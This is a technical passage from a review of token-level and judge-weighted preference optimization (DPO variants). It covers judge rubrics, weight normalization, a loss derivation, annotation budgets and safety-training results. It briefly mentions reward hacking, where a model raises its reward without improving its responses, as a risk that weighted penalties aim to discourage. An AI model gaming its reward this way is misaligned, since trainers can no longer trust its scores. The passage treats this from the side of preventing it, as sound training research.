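Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision*, brought minimal edits to reinforcement learning. Claude-2, a commercial model from Anthropic, edited the less preferred response in each pair. Xu and colleagues discarded the original preferred response and trained a reward model on the edited and unedited versions. They then tested LLaMA-7B against an OpenAI model:

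| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO on the original pairs | 46.5% |
| PPO on the edited pairs, one reward per response | 51.2% |
| PPO on the edited pairs, one reward per token | 51.6% |

Almost all of the gain comes from the edited pairs. Token rewards add another 0.4 points, which could be chance because the margin of error is 1.8 points. Claude also graded the answers, so the gain may partly reflect bias toward its own edits.

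CH-Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern with preference losses. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rewrite the disliked spans one at a time, and paired each version with the next. Human judges' comparisons gave models trained on these pairs an Elo rating (a score based on head-to-head comparisons) of 1634, compared with 1465 for ordinary preference pairs. Pairing only the original with the final version gave 1612, not significantly lower, so rewriting mattered more than separating the individual edits.

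In their experiments, DPO sometimes failed completely on the single-edit pairs, which also confirms the danger of nearly identical responses described earlier. They used a different loss designed for similar responses. A trainer who wants to keep DPO and the original pair can use the rewrite only to locate errors, giving more weight to the deleted words in the rejected response and leaving the rewrite out of training.

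The methods differ in what the judge returns and in how the result enters training:

| Method | Unit | What the judge returns | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2D-DPO, Li and colleagues | Sentence | Five scores per sentence | Preference loss |
| Step-DPO | Reasoning step | The first faulty step | Preference loss |
| CH-Wang and colleagues | Span and edit | Human annotators mark spans; a model rewrites them | Preference loss |
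| Text2Grad, Wang and colleagues | Span | A critique with good and poor phrases | Reinforcement learning |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Word | A relevance score per word and one overall | Reinforcement learning |
| FIGA, Guo and colleagues | Edit | A revised response | Weighted fine-tuning |
| Xu and colleagues | Edit | A revised response | Reinforcement learning |

### From words and quotations to tokens

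The judge and the policy may split the same text into different tokens. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of "relevant", which one model might split into "re" and "levant" and another into "relev" and "ant". Trainers cannot expect a judge to know the policy's tokens, so they ask it for words or exact quotations and match these to the tokens by character position.

Suppose the judge quotes "74" from the rejected pencil response. A program searches the text and finds the quotation at characters 56 and 57, counting from zero. It then splits the whole response with the policy's tokenizer, which can give each token's start and end positions, and selects every token that overlaps those two characters. Splitting "74" by itself would be less reliable because many tokenizers attach the space before a word to the word's first token, so the same characters can form different tokens in isolation.

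A word may still cover several tokens. For example, the policy's tokenizer might keep "capital" whole but split "Canberra" into "Can", "ber" and "ra", while the judge scores both words 0.6.

| Word | Tokens | Copied score per token | Total weight | Divided score per token | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| capital | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Canberra | 3 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Copying the score to each token triples the total weight of "Canberra", although the judge rated the two words equally. The remedy is to divide the word's score $s$ by its number of tokens $n$, so that each token gets

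$$w_t = \frac{s}{n}$$

and the total is $s$ however the tokenizer splits the word. This matters most when a trainer scales all the weights in a response to a fixed sum. Without division, long names and technical terms would take weight from other words just because they have more pieces.

Copying is sometimes the right choice. A word's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios, so copying a score of 0.6 to each token multiplies the whole word's log-ratio by 0.6, however many tokens it has. If every score is 1, copying reproduces ordinary DPO, but division does not. Division can also weaken a word too much. After "Can" in a sentence about Australia's capital, both the policy and the reference model will probably assign "ber" and "ra" probabilities close to 1, so nearly all of the word's log-ratio comes from "Can". Dividing the score by three then cuts the word's effect to about a third.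 Copying therefore suits scores meant to scale a word's normal effect in DPO, while division suits scores that represent shares of a fixed total.

The same choice between copying a reward to every token and dividing it among them applies to longer spans. The good phrases in Text2Grad's summaries ranged from 2 to 27 tokens, so copying gave the longest more than 13 times the total reward of the shortest. Wang and colleagues also tried two unequal ways of spreading the reward within a phrase. ROUGE-L was 0.291 with equal rewards, 0.237 when nouns and verbs got full rewards and other words got 0.2, and 0.253 when the reward fell steadily from 1 to 0.1 along the phrase. But both unequal methods also reduced the total reward, and neither adjusted it for phrase length, so the comparison doesn't show whether dividing the reward is better than copying it.

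### Misquoted, repeated and missing spans

A judge can misquote by correcting a spelling mistake, dropping a word or changing a quotation mark. The search then finds nothing, and a program that doesn't check for this leaves the span unweighted without warning. In Text2Grad, 0.93 percent of spans for code, 1.30 percent for summaries and 2.47 percent for general questions had no match, even though the instructions called for exact quotations. Wang and colleagues removed the failures automatically. A less drastic option is to search again after making spaces and quotation marks uniform, then ask the judge to try again if there is still no match.

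Repeated text is more dangerous because the search succeeds but may find the wrong occurrence. The number 12 occurs twice in the pencil response, and a search for "7" finds the 7 in the multiplication but also the first digit of 74. The program should count the matches and reject a quotation with more than one, unless the judge's answer identifies the occurrence.

The output format can also hide repeated words. Ouyang and colleagues prompt the judge for a JSON object, a list of name-value pairs in which each word is a name. If "boston" appears in two suggested searches, the object has two entries with the same name, and most programs keep only the last. Numbering the words avoids this and lets the program check that the judge has scored all of them.

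The judge can also list the same phrase as both good and poor. In Text2Grad's published procedure, a later label overwrites an earlier one, so the order of the list determines whether the phrase's tokens get +1 or −1. Rejecting the contradictory answer and asking the judge again is safer.

Missing spans are hardest to catch because the judge may leave text unmarked when it finds no fault, overlooks one, or reaches the limit on the number of quotations. If the default weight for unmarked text is 0, the policy learns nothing from an error that the judge missed. A small positive default keeps some of DPO's ordinary signal on those tokens.

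### A template for the rubric and output

The template below asks for factual errors in one response. The output is filled in for the pencil example.

```text
TASK
Judge factual and arithmetical correctness only.
Ignore style and length.

PROMPT: {prompt}
KNOWN ANSWER: {answer or test results, if available}
RESPONSE: {response with numbered sentences}

SEVERITY
0 = no error (for the overall score only)
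1 = an error that leaves the main answer correct
2 = an error or omission that makes the main answer wrong

INSTRUCTIONS
First write a one- or two-sentence critique.
Then list up to three errors. For each, copy the shortest
wrong phrase exactly and give its sentence number. If the
phrase occurs more than once in that sentence, say which
occurrence is wrong.
If there are no errors, return an empty list.
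Describe missing content under "omissions". Do not mark
other words in place of missing content.

OUTPUT: JSON only
{
  "critique": "Seven times 12 is 84, not 74.",
  "errors": [
    {"sentence": 1, "quote": "74",
     "occurrence": 1, "severity": 2}
  ],
  "omissions": [],
  "overall": 2
}
```

| Element | Reason |
|---|---|
| One quality | A score for correctness should not depend on style. |
| One response, without its preference label | A judge that knows which response lost may look for faults that justify the label. |
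| Known answer or test results | The judge can compare the response with evidence instead of relying on its own calculation. |
| Described severity levels | A person can check whether an error changes the main answer, but not whether it deserves 0.6 or 0.7. |
| Critique before quotations | Text2Grad did better when GPT-4o reasoned before choosing phrases. |
| Limit of three errors | It discourages the judge from marking most of the text. Long responses may need a higher limit. |
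| Exact quotation, sentence number and occurrence | A program can find the characters and tell repeated phrases apart. |
| Empty list allowed | The judge does not have to invent an error in a correct response. |
| Separate omissions | Accurate words do not take the blame for missing ones. |
| Overall severity | A score of 2 with no listed error or omission reveals an incomplete answer. |
| JSON only | A program can reject malformed output and request it again before training starts. |

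## Turning the judge's scores into weights

In the pencil example, the template's output gives "74" a severity of 2 and leaves the other 19 tokens unmarked. The loss requires a weight for every token, so a trainer has to choose a formula that converts severities into weights.

An error deserves a high weight in a rejected response, but a low one in a chosen response. With severity $s_t$ from 0 to 2, a simple rule for the raw weights is

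$$u_t^{-} = 0.1 + 0.45\,s_t, \qquad u_t^{+} = 1 - 0.45\,s_t$$

The rejected pencil response then has a raw weight of 1 on "74" and 0.1 elsewhere, while a chosen response without errors has 1 throughout. Using the rejected response's formula for both would train the model most strongly towards the chosen response's mistakes. If the rubric scores quality instead of errors, both signs have to change.

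It is better to store the scores themselves and compute the weights when training starts, because the formula can then be changed without calling the judge again. *SP²DPO* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does this for whole pairs. Its judges rate how large and how certain the difference between two responses is, and a program computes the training constant from the stored ratings.

### A fixed total for each response

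The raw weights of the rejected pencil response add up to 2.9, compared with 20 under DPO. They would add up to 2 if the judge had found no error, and to 20 if it had marked every token as a serious error. Without normalization, the strength of the update therefore depends on how much text the judge marks.

Multiplying every weight by the same factor does little harm, because it has the same effect as multiplying $\beta$ by that factor, which the trainer can correct. A factor that varies between responses is worse, because it unintentionally makes some responses count up to ten times as much as others.

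Huang and colleagues fix the total at the response's length $n$:

$$w_t = n\,\frac{u_t}{\sum_k u_k}$$

The average weight is then 1, as in DPO. In the pencil response, "74" gets a weight of 6.9 and every other token gets 0.69. If the judge marked every token or none, the raw weights are all equal and each token gets a weight of 1.

This rule keeps DPO's difference in total weight between long and short responses. Li, Huzhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization* that this difference causes length bias, the tendency of DPO-trained models to write longer answers that are no better. They say the chosen response is usually longer and so has more total weight. Their method, OTPO, gives both responses the same total weight, equal to the length of the shorter one.

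How much this matters depends on the data. In one of Huang and colleagues' datasets, chosen responses averaged 269 tokens and rejected ones 235. In the other, chosen responses were slightly shorter, averaging 357 tokens compared with 366 for rejected ones.

A third option is to make each response's weights add up to 1. For a chosen response of 40 tokens and a rejected one of 80, the rules give these totals:

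| Rule | Chosen total | Rejected total | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No normalization | Varies | Varies | The amount of marked text changes the update |
| Own length | 40 | 80 | Same totals as DPO, including its length difference |
| Shorter length | 40 | 40 | Each token of the longer response counts less |
| Sum of 1 | 1 | 1 | As above, and $\beta$ must be much larger |

Huang and colleagues tested weights that sum to 1 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, taking the weights from the model's own attention. They raised $\beta$ from 0.005 to 2, which kept the overall strength about the same because 0.005 times 360 tokens is 1.8. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 60.8 to 62.0 percent, but the win rate on Arena-Hard fell from 52.1 to 44.6 percent and the MT-Bench score fell from 7.19 to 6.79. Huang and colleagues suspect that this version optimizes the average reward per token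 instead of the total.

The best starting point is to scale the judge's weights so that they sum to the response's length. Each response then has the same total weight as in DPO, so a comparison with DPO tests only how the weight is distributed among tokens. If the trained model's answers grow longer without getting better, giving every response the same total weight is worth trying.

### Floors, caps and negative scores

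Normalization can turn moderate raw weights into extreme ones. If the raw weights lie between a floor $f$ and a cap $c$, the normalized weights lie between $f/c$ and $c/f$. With a floor of 0.1 and a cap of 1, no token can count more than ten times as much as in DPO. With a floor of 0, this limit no longer applies. If only one token in a 200-token response were marked, it would get a weight of 200.

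Huang and colleagues' attention weights were very uneven, with the heaviest token holding 9 to 12 percent of a response's total on average, or a weight of roughly 30 for responses of this length. Huang and colleagues corrected only the first token, which language models attend to heavily whatever it is, by resetting its weight to the average. Without this correction, the first token held about 8 percent of the total in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Three of the four test scores were then slightly lower and one was slightly higher, so a single misplaced weight of that size did little damage.

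A trainer who wants a tighter limit can apply a second cap after normalization and spread the excess weight over the other tokens. With a cap of 5, "74" gets 5 and the other 19 tokens share the remaining 15, or 0.79 each. The error's share of the total weight falls from 34 to 25 percent.

Asking the judge more than once also guards against extreme scores. He and colleagues use three differently worded prompts and take the median score. In their example, the scores are 0.05, 0.06 and 0.90. The median is 0.06, while the outlier pulls the mean up to 0.34. The same method works for token weights, provided the three answers score the same segments.

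Tokens without a score need a default weight. Huang and colleagues use 0 for tokens that they cannot match to an attention value, although they usually match more than 95 percent. Matching was much harder when they asked the model to split a response into parts and write a score for each. They discarded pairs in which less than 90 percent of either response had a score, which left 10,111 of 59,876 training pairs. An average weight is a safer default than 0 because a failed match is not evidence that a token is unimportant.

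Some rubrics allow negative scores, for instance from −1 for harmful text to +1 for helpful text. A negative weight reverses the direction of training for that token, so DPO would lower the token's probability in a chosen response. That may be right for a clear error, but scores near zero are often negative by accident, and these would reverse training on tokens the judge had not clearly rated as harmful. Raising negative weights to the floor avoids this.

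Liu and colleagues use a formula that cannot produce negative weights:

$$w_t = k\,e^{\mu\,\mathrm{clamp}(s_t,\,L,\,U)}$$

The clamp replaces scores below $L$ with $L$ and scores above $U$ with $U$. Liu and colleagues add it because the updates are noisy when these weights have no limits. With $k = \mu = 1$ and limits of −1 and 1, the weights range from 0.37 to 2.72. A negative $\mu$ gives lower scores higher weights, so the same quality scores can give bad text a high weight in a rejected response.

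### Deriving the weighted loss

DPO's loss comes from a goal in reinforcement learning. Let $g(y)$ be the reward, a hidden measure of a response's quality. The policy should maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\Big[g(y)-\beta\sum_t \ell_t\Big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}$ is the average over responses that the policy writes. The sum is the response's log-ratio. Its average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from the reference model, and $\beta$ is the price of moving.

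Huang and colleagues weight the price of each token:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\Big[g(y)-\beta\sum_t w_t\,\ell_t\Big]$$

They then follow Rafailov and colleagues' derivation for DPO.

1. Define a weighted log-probability for the policy, $\log\tilde p(y)=\sum_t w_t\log p(y_t\mid y_{<t})$, and $\log\tilde q(y)$ in the same way for the reference model. The penalty becomes $\beta\log(\tilde p/\tilde q)$.
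2. Take as the solution $\tilde p^{*}(y)=\tilde q(y)\,e^{g(y)/\beta}/Z$, where $Z$ depends only on the prompt.
3. Take logarithms and solve for the reward: $g(y)=\beta\sum_t w_t\,\ell_t^{*}+\beta\log Z$. The star marks log-ratios of the solution.
4. Assume that the probability of preferring $y^+$ is $\sigma(g(y^+)-g(y^-))$. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which DPO also uses. Both responses have the same $Z$, so it cancels and leaves $\sigma(\beta M_w)$.
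5. Put the policy in training in place of the solution and take the negative logarithm:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma(\beta M_w)$$

Step 2 is only approximate. In ordinary DPO, maximizing the objective means minimizing the KL divergence between the policy and a target, which is smallest exactly when the two are equal. In the weighted version, the average is over responses from $p$ but the logarithm contains $\tilde p$, so the expression is no longer a KL divergence and the policy in step 2 may not be the best one. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this and call the policy "near-optimal".

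The step would be exact if each weight were positive and depended only on the text before its token. One could then solve the problem backwards from the last token. Each weighted log-ratio, times $\beta$, would equal the change in expected future value when the policy adds that token, and these changes would add up to the reward minus a constant. A judge's weights do not meet this condition, because the weight of "74" depends on the token itself and, after normalization, on everything that follows.

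Huang and colleagues prove a limit on the error, but it is too loose to help in practice. It concerns the total variation distance between their solution and the true optimum, which runs from 0 for identical policies to 1 for policies with nothing in common. If average response length is about $n$ for all the policies involved, the limit simplifies to

$$2\sqrt{\delta\,C\,n}$$

where $\delta$ is the largest amount by which any weight differs from 1, and $C$ is the largest log-ratio of any token, ignoring its sign. For responses of 360 tokens, the limit is below 1 only if $\delta C$ is below 0.0007. With weights near 30, the policy would have to be almost identical to the reference model. The theorem shows that the error vanishes as the weights approach 1, but it gives no assurance for weights that differ enough to matter.

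The objective also requires weights for every response the policy might write, but the judge has scored only the stored ones.

*TGDPO* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives a similar loss by treating each token as a separate problem and multiplying $\beta$ by a positive function of the token's reward. The derivation makes its own approximation by treating the text before each token as if it came from a fixed dataset rather than from the policy. It also divides by the token's weight, so it doesn't cover weights of zero. In the loss, a zero weight leaves the token out, but then nothing keeps the policy close to the reference model on that token.

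### Are important tokens held more tightly?

The weights multiply the penalty for moving away from the reference model, so a token with weight 2 incurs twice the penalty of a token with weight 1 that moves equally far. Huang and colleagues conclude that important tokens are more strictly controlled. They consider this useful because these tokens dominate the reward, and pushing them to extremes would raise it the most. A larger penalty should discourage reward hacking, which means raising the reward without improving the response.

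The conclusion holds if each token has its own fixed reward. Suppose one token's reward is 1 higher than its alternative's, and $\beta$ is 0.1. By TGDPO's formula, the gap between their log-ratios under the best policy is 10 at weight 1 but only 5 at weight 2.

But a preference pair only encourages a larger weighted sum, which training can reach in many ways, so it does not fix a reward for each token. Take two tokens of a chosen response with weights 1.6 and 0.4, and suppose training stops when their weighted log-ratios add up to 10. If the log-ratios can move independently, each moves in proportion to its weight, so the more important token ends at about 5.9 and the other at 1.5. Under DPO, which weights tokens equally, both would end at 5.

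Huang and colleagues' gradient analysis also shows larger updates for tokens with higher weights. Their claim is therefore correct about the penalty in the objective, but it does not imply that important tokens will stay closer to the reference model. They support the claim with a mathematical argument and do not measure how far the tokens moved.

### Weights inside the logistic function or on separate losses

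The derivation puts the weights inside the logistic function $\sigma$, whereas AW-DPO puts them on separate losses for the reasoning and the answer. The two designs are easy to confuse in Hu and colleagues' paper because it uses $w$ both for these weights and for a mask of zeros and ones that selects the segment.

For two segments with margins $M_1$ and $M_2$, the losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{inside}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta(w_1M_1+w_2M_2)\big)$$

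$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{separate}}=-v_1\log\sigma(\beta M_1)-v_2\log\sigma(\beta M_2)$$

The gradient coefficient of a segment is the strength with which training pushes its margin up. For segment $k$ it is

$$\beta\,w_k\,\sigma(-\beta M_w)\ \text{(inside)}, \qquad \beta\,v_k\,\sigma(-\beta M_k)\ \text{(separate)}$$

When the weights are applied inside the function, both segments share one factor that depends on the whole weighted margin, so the ratio of their coefficients always equals the ratio of their weights. With separate losses, each segment has its own factor, which shrinks as that segment improves.

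Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the policy already ranks the first segment correctly, with a margin of +10, but ranks the second wrongly, with a margin of −10. The weights are 0.4 and 1.6 inside a single loss, or 0.2 and 0.8 on separate losses, which is a ratio of 1 to 4 in both cases.

- Inside, the weighted margin is 4 − 16 = −12. The shared factor is $\sigma(1.2)$, about 0.77, and the coefficients are 0.031 and 0.123, a ratio of 1 to 4.
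- With separate losses, the factors are $\sigma(-1)$, about 0.27, and $\sigma(1)$, about 0.73. The coefficients are 0.005 and 0.058, a ratio of about 1 to 11.

The contrast grows if the first segment is long reasoning whose margin has reached +100:

| Margins | Inside: first | Inside: second | Separate: first | Separate: second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 and −10 | 0.031 | 0.123 | 0.005 | 0.058 |
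| +100 and −10 | 0.003 | 0.013 | 0.000001 | 0.058 |

If one function combines the margins for the reasoning and the answer, the large margin on the reasoning almost stops training on the answer, although the answer is still wrong. Separate losses keep correcting the answer.

Giving each segment its own loss requires a stronger assumption, because each segment is then treated as a separate preference pair. A positive weight is correct only if the chosen response's segment is better than the rejected one's. The original label compares only whole responses, and the reasoning in a chosen response can be worse than the reasoning in the rejected one. The segments must also correspond, as the two responses' answers do. Single tokens usually have no counterpart in the other response, so token weights belong inside the function.

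Negative weights are also less dangerous there, because the loss cannot fall below zero and its gradient shrinks toward zero once the whole weighted margin is large. A negative weight on a separate loss removes both limits, as can happen in AW-DPO.

### Weighting a whole pair

Some pairs deserve more influence than others, for example because the difference is serious and the label certain. A trainer can multiply such a pair's loss by a constant $c$, or give the pair its own value of $\beta$, known as its temperature. He and colleagues choose the temperature. They multiply the judge's score for the size of the difference by its score for confidence, both from 0 to 1, and map the product linearly to a temperature $b$:

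$$b = 0.03 + 0.27 \times \text{size} \times \text{confidence}$$

The floor of 0.03 keeps some signal from doubtful pairs, and the cap of 0.3 prevents one pair with an unusual score from dominating.

They also prove that changing a pair's temperature differs from multiplying its loss. The gradient coefficients for a pair with margin $M$ are

$$b\,\sigma(-bM)\ \text{(own temperature)}, \qquad c\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta M)\ \text{(multiplied loss)}$$

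For the two to be the same throughout training, $c$ would have to equal

$$c=\frac{b\,\sigma(-bM)}{\beta\,\sigma(-\beta M)}$$

at every margin. Unless $b=\beta$, the right side changes with $M$, so no constant $c$ works. For $b=0.3$ and $\beta=0.1$, the required values are:

| Margin | Coefficient at 0.3 | Coefficient at 0.1 | Required $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.286 | 0.073 | 3.9 |
| 0 | 0.150 | 0.050 | 3.0 |
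| +10 | 0.014 | 0.027 | 0.5 |
| +20 | 0.0007 | 0.012 | 0.06 |

He et al. assume at least three different nonzero margins. Two would not be enough, because the required $c$ rises and then falls as the margin grows, so two different margins can require the same $c$. A pair's margin takes many more than three values during training. The proof compares coefficients pair by pair, so it also assumes that the gradients of different pairs cannot compensate for one another.

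As the table shows, tripling the temperature triples the push at the start but makes it fade much sooner, while tripling the loss triples the push at every margin. A low temperature gives a gentler push that lasts longer, so it does not necessarily keep the policy close to the reference model.

Raising a pair's temperature from 0.1 to 0.3 is the same as giving every token in both responses a weight of 3. It changes how strongly and for how long training updates the model on the pair, but not how the update is divided among the tokens. Normalizing token weights to an average of 1 removes this common factor. A trainer can therefore control the strength of the update and its division among tokens separately with the loss $-\log\sigma(b\,M_w)$, where the pair's temperature $b$ reflects how much the pair should count and the token weights reflect where the difference lies. If the judge's output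 suggests that the labels on the Canberra and Sydney answers were swapped, a low temperature weakens the whole harmful update, whereas normalized token weights could only move it to other tokens.

He and colleagues also compared their temperatures with random ones, a test of whether the judge's scores carry information.

### Signs of bad weights during training

Before training on real weights, the program should reproduce the DPO loss exactly when every weight is set to 1. During training, the loss alone gives little information, so the program should also record the weighted and unweighted margins, the log-probabilities of both responses, the size of each pair's gradient and the length of sample answers. Several of the signs below can also occur in plain DPO, so a DPO run on the same data is needed for comparison.

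| Sign | What it suggests | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The loss is not 0.69 before the first update | With weights inside the function, the policy and reference model differ or the program has an error. With separate losses, the weights may not add up to 1. | Check the two models, then the weights |
| The loss falls below zero | A separate loss has a negative weight | Remove negative weights or move the weights inside |
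| A few pairs produce most of the gradient | Extreme scores, a missing cap or a denominator near zero | Read those pairs and lower the cap |
| The weighted margin grows while the unweighted one shrinks | A few heavy tokens decide the comparison | Raise the floor or lower the cap |
| The chosen response loses probability faster than under DPO | Heavy weights in the rejected response fall on words that both responses share | Give matching words the same weight in both |
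| Sample answers contain broken grammar or formatting | Tokens with little weight have drifted | Raise the floor |
| Sample answers grow longer without improving | The chosen responses have more total weight | Give both responses the same total |
| Code or lists have mostly default weights | The program failed to match the judge's quotations | Check the character positions |
| Heavy weights remain on errors the policy no longer makes | The stored weights have gone stale | Stop earlier or compute new weights |

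## What the annotation costs

Companies charge for commercial judges by the token, and the text a judge writes usually costs more than the text it reads. For a whole dataset, the cost in dollars is

$$\text{cost}=N\,m\,\frac{T_{\text{in}}\,p_{\text{in}}+T_{\text{out}}\,p_{\text{out}}}{10^{6}}$$

where $N$ is the number of preference pairs and $m$ is the number of calls to the judge for each pair. $T_{\text{in}}$ and $T_{\text{out}}$ are the input and output tokens in one call, and $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are their prices per million. He and colleagues use the same formula for SP²DPO, with separate prices for each judge and an extra factor for retries.

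Several common precautions raise the number of calls. A judge that compares two responses may favour whichever comes first, so trainers often ask again with the order swapped, which doubles the number of calls. 2D-DPO uses a separate prompt for each of five qualities, which multiplies it by five. He et al. combined three judges with three rubrics, which makes nine calls per pair. The 61,023 pairs they sent out therefore required 549,207 calls, which would take about 15 hours at ten calls a second.

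Retries add few calls if a retry is no more likely to fail than the first attempt. If 5 percent of answers are malformed, for example, each valid answer takes about 1.05 calls. But if a company's content filter blocks a text, it will probably block it again. He and colleagues allowed three retries and discarded any pair without nine valid answers, which removed 1,063 pairs, or 1.7 percent. If failures were independent, a failure rate of 0.2 percent per answer after retries would be enough to lose that many.

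### A worked budget

Suppose a dataset has 60,000 pairs. The chosen responses average 269 tokens and the rejected ones 235, as in one of Huang and colleagues' datasets. The prompt takes 150 tokens and the rubric 300. The judge costs 2 dollars per million input tokens and 10 dollars per million output tokens. These are round numbers for illustration, not any company's current prices.

If one call covers both responses, the judge reads 954 tokens. Scores for a few segments fit into 64 output tokens, the limit that He and colleagues set for their judges. Reading then costs 114 dollars and writing 38, for a total of about 153 dollars. Other designs change the total as follows:

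| Design | Calls per pair | Input tokens per pair | Output tokens per pair | Cost in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segment scores, both responses in one call | 1 | 954 | 64 | 153 |
| Segment scores, one response per call | 2 | 1,404 | 128 | 245 |
| Segment scores, five qualities separately | 5 | 4,770 | 320 | 764 |
| Segment scores, three judges and three rubrics | 9 | 8,586 | 576 | 1,376 |
| Word scores, both responses in one call | 1 | 954 | 2,016 | 1,324 |
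| Word scores, three judges and three rubrics | 9 | 8,586 | 18,144 | 11,917 |

Word scores are expensive because the judge has to repeat each word and add a number and punctuation. The table assumes four output tokens for every response token. At that ratio, scoring a million response tokens costs 40 dollars, compared with 2 dollars for reading them.

The gap between the cost of segment scores and word scores widens with long reasoning. If both responses had 5,000 tokens, segment scores would cost about 1,292 dollars and word scores about 25,254, assuming the segment scores still fit into 64 tokens. A list of errors, like the one in the template above, avoids most of this expense because its length depends on the number of errors, not the response's length. The template's critique adds only 48 dollars at 40 tokens per response.

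Prices change often, and He and colleagues recommend recording the date of the price list and the billing mode with any cost estimate. To use a current price list, put its prices into these formulas for one call per pair:

$$\text{segment scores}=57.24\,p_{\text{in}}+3.84\,p_{\text{out}}$$

$$\text{word scores}=57.24\,p_{\text{in}}+120.96\,p_{\text{out}}$$

Three billing details can change the result considerably.

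- **Hidden reasoning.** Many recent models reason before they answer, and companies commonly bill these tokens as output even if the customer never sees them. An average of 500 per call would raise the cost of one scoring pass from 153 to 453 dollars, and of nine calls per pair from 1,376 to 4,076.
- **Batch processing.** Some companies charge less for jobs that can wait, which suits offline annotation. A discount of one half would bring segment scores down to 76 dollars and word scores to 662.
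- **Cached input.** A company may charge less for text that many calls have in common. The rubric is the same every time, but it accounts for only 36 of the 153 dollars, so the saving is small.

A trial run gives better estimates of token counts and failure rates than guesswork. At the example's prices, scoring 200 pairs costs about 50 cents.

### An open-weight judge in GPU hours

With an open-weight judge, the trainer pays for computing time instead. A common approximation is that a model performs two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes, and six for each token it trains on. We can use this to roughly compare the computation needed for the judge and the DPO run.

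In the example, a 70-billion-parameter judge processes 57.2 million input tokens and generates 3.8 million. DPO processes 48.2 million tokens in each pass through the dataset, because the prompt appears once with each response. The reference model also processes these tokens, but only once if the trainer stores its probabilities.

The estimates below are for Nvidia's A100, a graphics processor (GPU) with a peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. They assume it reaches 120 trillion for reading and training, and 30 trillion for writing, which is less efficient because the model produces one token at a time. Real speeds depend on the software and how many requests it handles together, so the estimates could easily be off by a factor of two.

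| Job | GPU hours |
|---|---|
| 8-billion-parameter judge, segment scores | 3 |
| 70-billion-parameter judge, segment scores | 24 |
| 70-billion-parameter judge, word scores | 175 |
| 70-billion-parameter judge, segment scores, nine calls per pair | 212 |
| DPO on an 8-billion-parameter policy, one pass | 7 |
| DPO on an 8-billion-parameter policy, three passes | 18 |

One round of segment scores from the large judge takes somewhat more computing than three passes of DPO. Word scores take about ten times as much as those three passes. Huang and colleagues' attention weights require almost no text generation, because the model only has to answer "A" or "B".

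The comparison improves when many training runs share the same scores. He et al. argue that using a judge's temperatures removes the need to search for the best $\beta$, which took three DPO runs per model in their study. Avoiding two of those runs saves 14 GPU hours per model in the example, or 56 hours for four models. That would be enough for one round of scoring by the large judge, but not for nine.

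Nine calls also did not reliably produce better models. The test was AlpacaEval, with win rates adjusted for answer length:

| Model | Best result with one call per pair | Result with nine calls per pair |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 7.55% | 6.82% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 42.15% | 41.02% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.13% | 34.19% |

The middle column shows the best of nine combinations of judge and rubric, chosen by the same test, so the result is partly luck. A combination picked in advance might do worse. Still, the results give little reason to pay for nine calls before trying one.

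### Measured costs

Few papers report their annotation costs, but *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does. Its dataset contains 103,000 training pairs in which both responses reach the correct answer but one reasons better. The judge, the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.2, used fewer than 12 billion tokens, which cost about $5,000, or 5 cents per retained pair.

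Most of the tokens went into preparing the text for comparison. To make long reasoning easier to compare, the judge first worked out which earlier steps each step depends on. This took about 30 calls for each of 180,000 responses, at roughly 1,000 tokens per call, or 5.4 billion tokens in total. The roughly 130,000 comparisons used another 3.6 billion. Each covered four aspects of quality and was repeated four times in different orders, followed by an overall verdict. Summaries, answer checks and other steps used the rest.

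One appendix gives the number of repetitions as four, and another gives it as six, three in each order. With six, the comparisons would have used about 5.4 billion tokens, and the total could have passed 12 billion. The $5,000 figure excludes the computing time used to generate the responses, which came from seven other models.

The 5-cent price is for judging whole reasoning traces, not for a set of token weights. Each retained pair used about 117,000 tokens, compared with 1,018 for segment scores in the worked budget. The average price per token is more useful for planning. At about 42 cents per million tokens, the 61 million tokens in the budget's first design would cost about 25 dollars instead of 153.

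For AW-DPO, Hu and colleagues report that building the dataset is the slowest step, while training takes about as long as ordinary DPO. They do not give hours or dollars, but the design explains much of the delay. Every prompt requires five new responses, and the judge has to score all of them before the program can check whether any two differ enough to form a pair.

This is wasteful when the model is already fairly safe. After safety training with reasoning, Llama-2-7B gave harmful help on 7.6 percent of the SORRY-Bench prompts. If it responded harmfully to the dataset's prompts at the same rate, and independently each time, only about a third of the prompts would yield at least one harmful response in five. The other two thirds would cost just as much to score but produce few pairs or none. Responses to the same prompt tend to resemble each other, which would lower the yield further, but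 the dataset's prompts may also elicit harmful responses more often, which would raise it.

Testing the finished models also costs money. Salinas, Swelam and Hutter (2025) put the price of grading one model on AlpacaEval at about 24 dollars in *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost*. Seven such tests would cost more than the segment scores in the worked budget.

### Reusing one model's data for another

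Hu and colleagues tested whether they could save time by using one AW-DPO dataset for several models. They generated the responses with a Llama-2-7B model that had already undergone safety training with reasoning, and had the judge score them. They then trained three other models on the resulting pairs and weights. The table compares these three models with models trained on pairs of their own responses.

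| Model | Attack success before AW-DPO | With own data | With reused data | Successful prompts out of 9,240, own → reused | Utility, own → reused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.60% | 0.58% | 1.85% | 54 → 171 | 48.52% → 50.66% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.42% | 0.81% | 1.69% | 75 → 156 | 58.27% → 59.41% |
| Mistral-7B | 6.57% | 0.91% | 3.05% | 84 → 282 | 54.70% → 55.73% |

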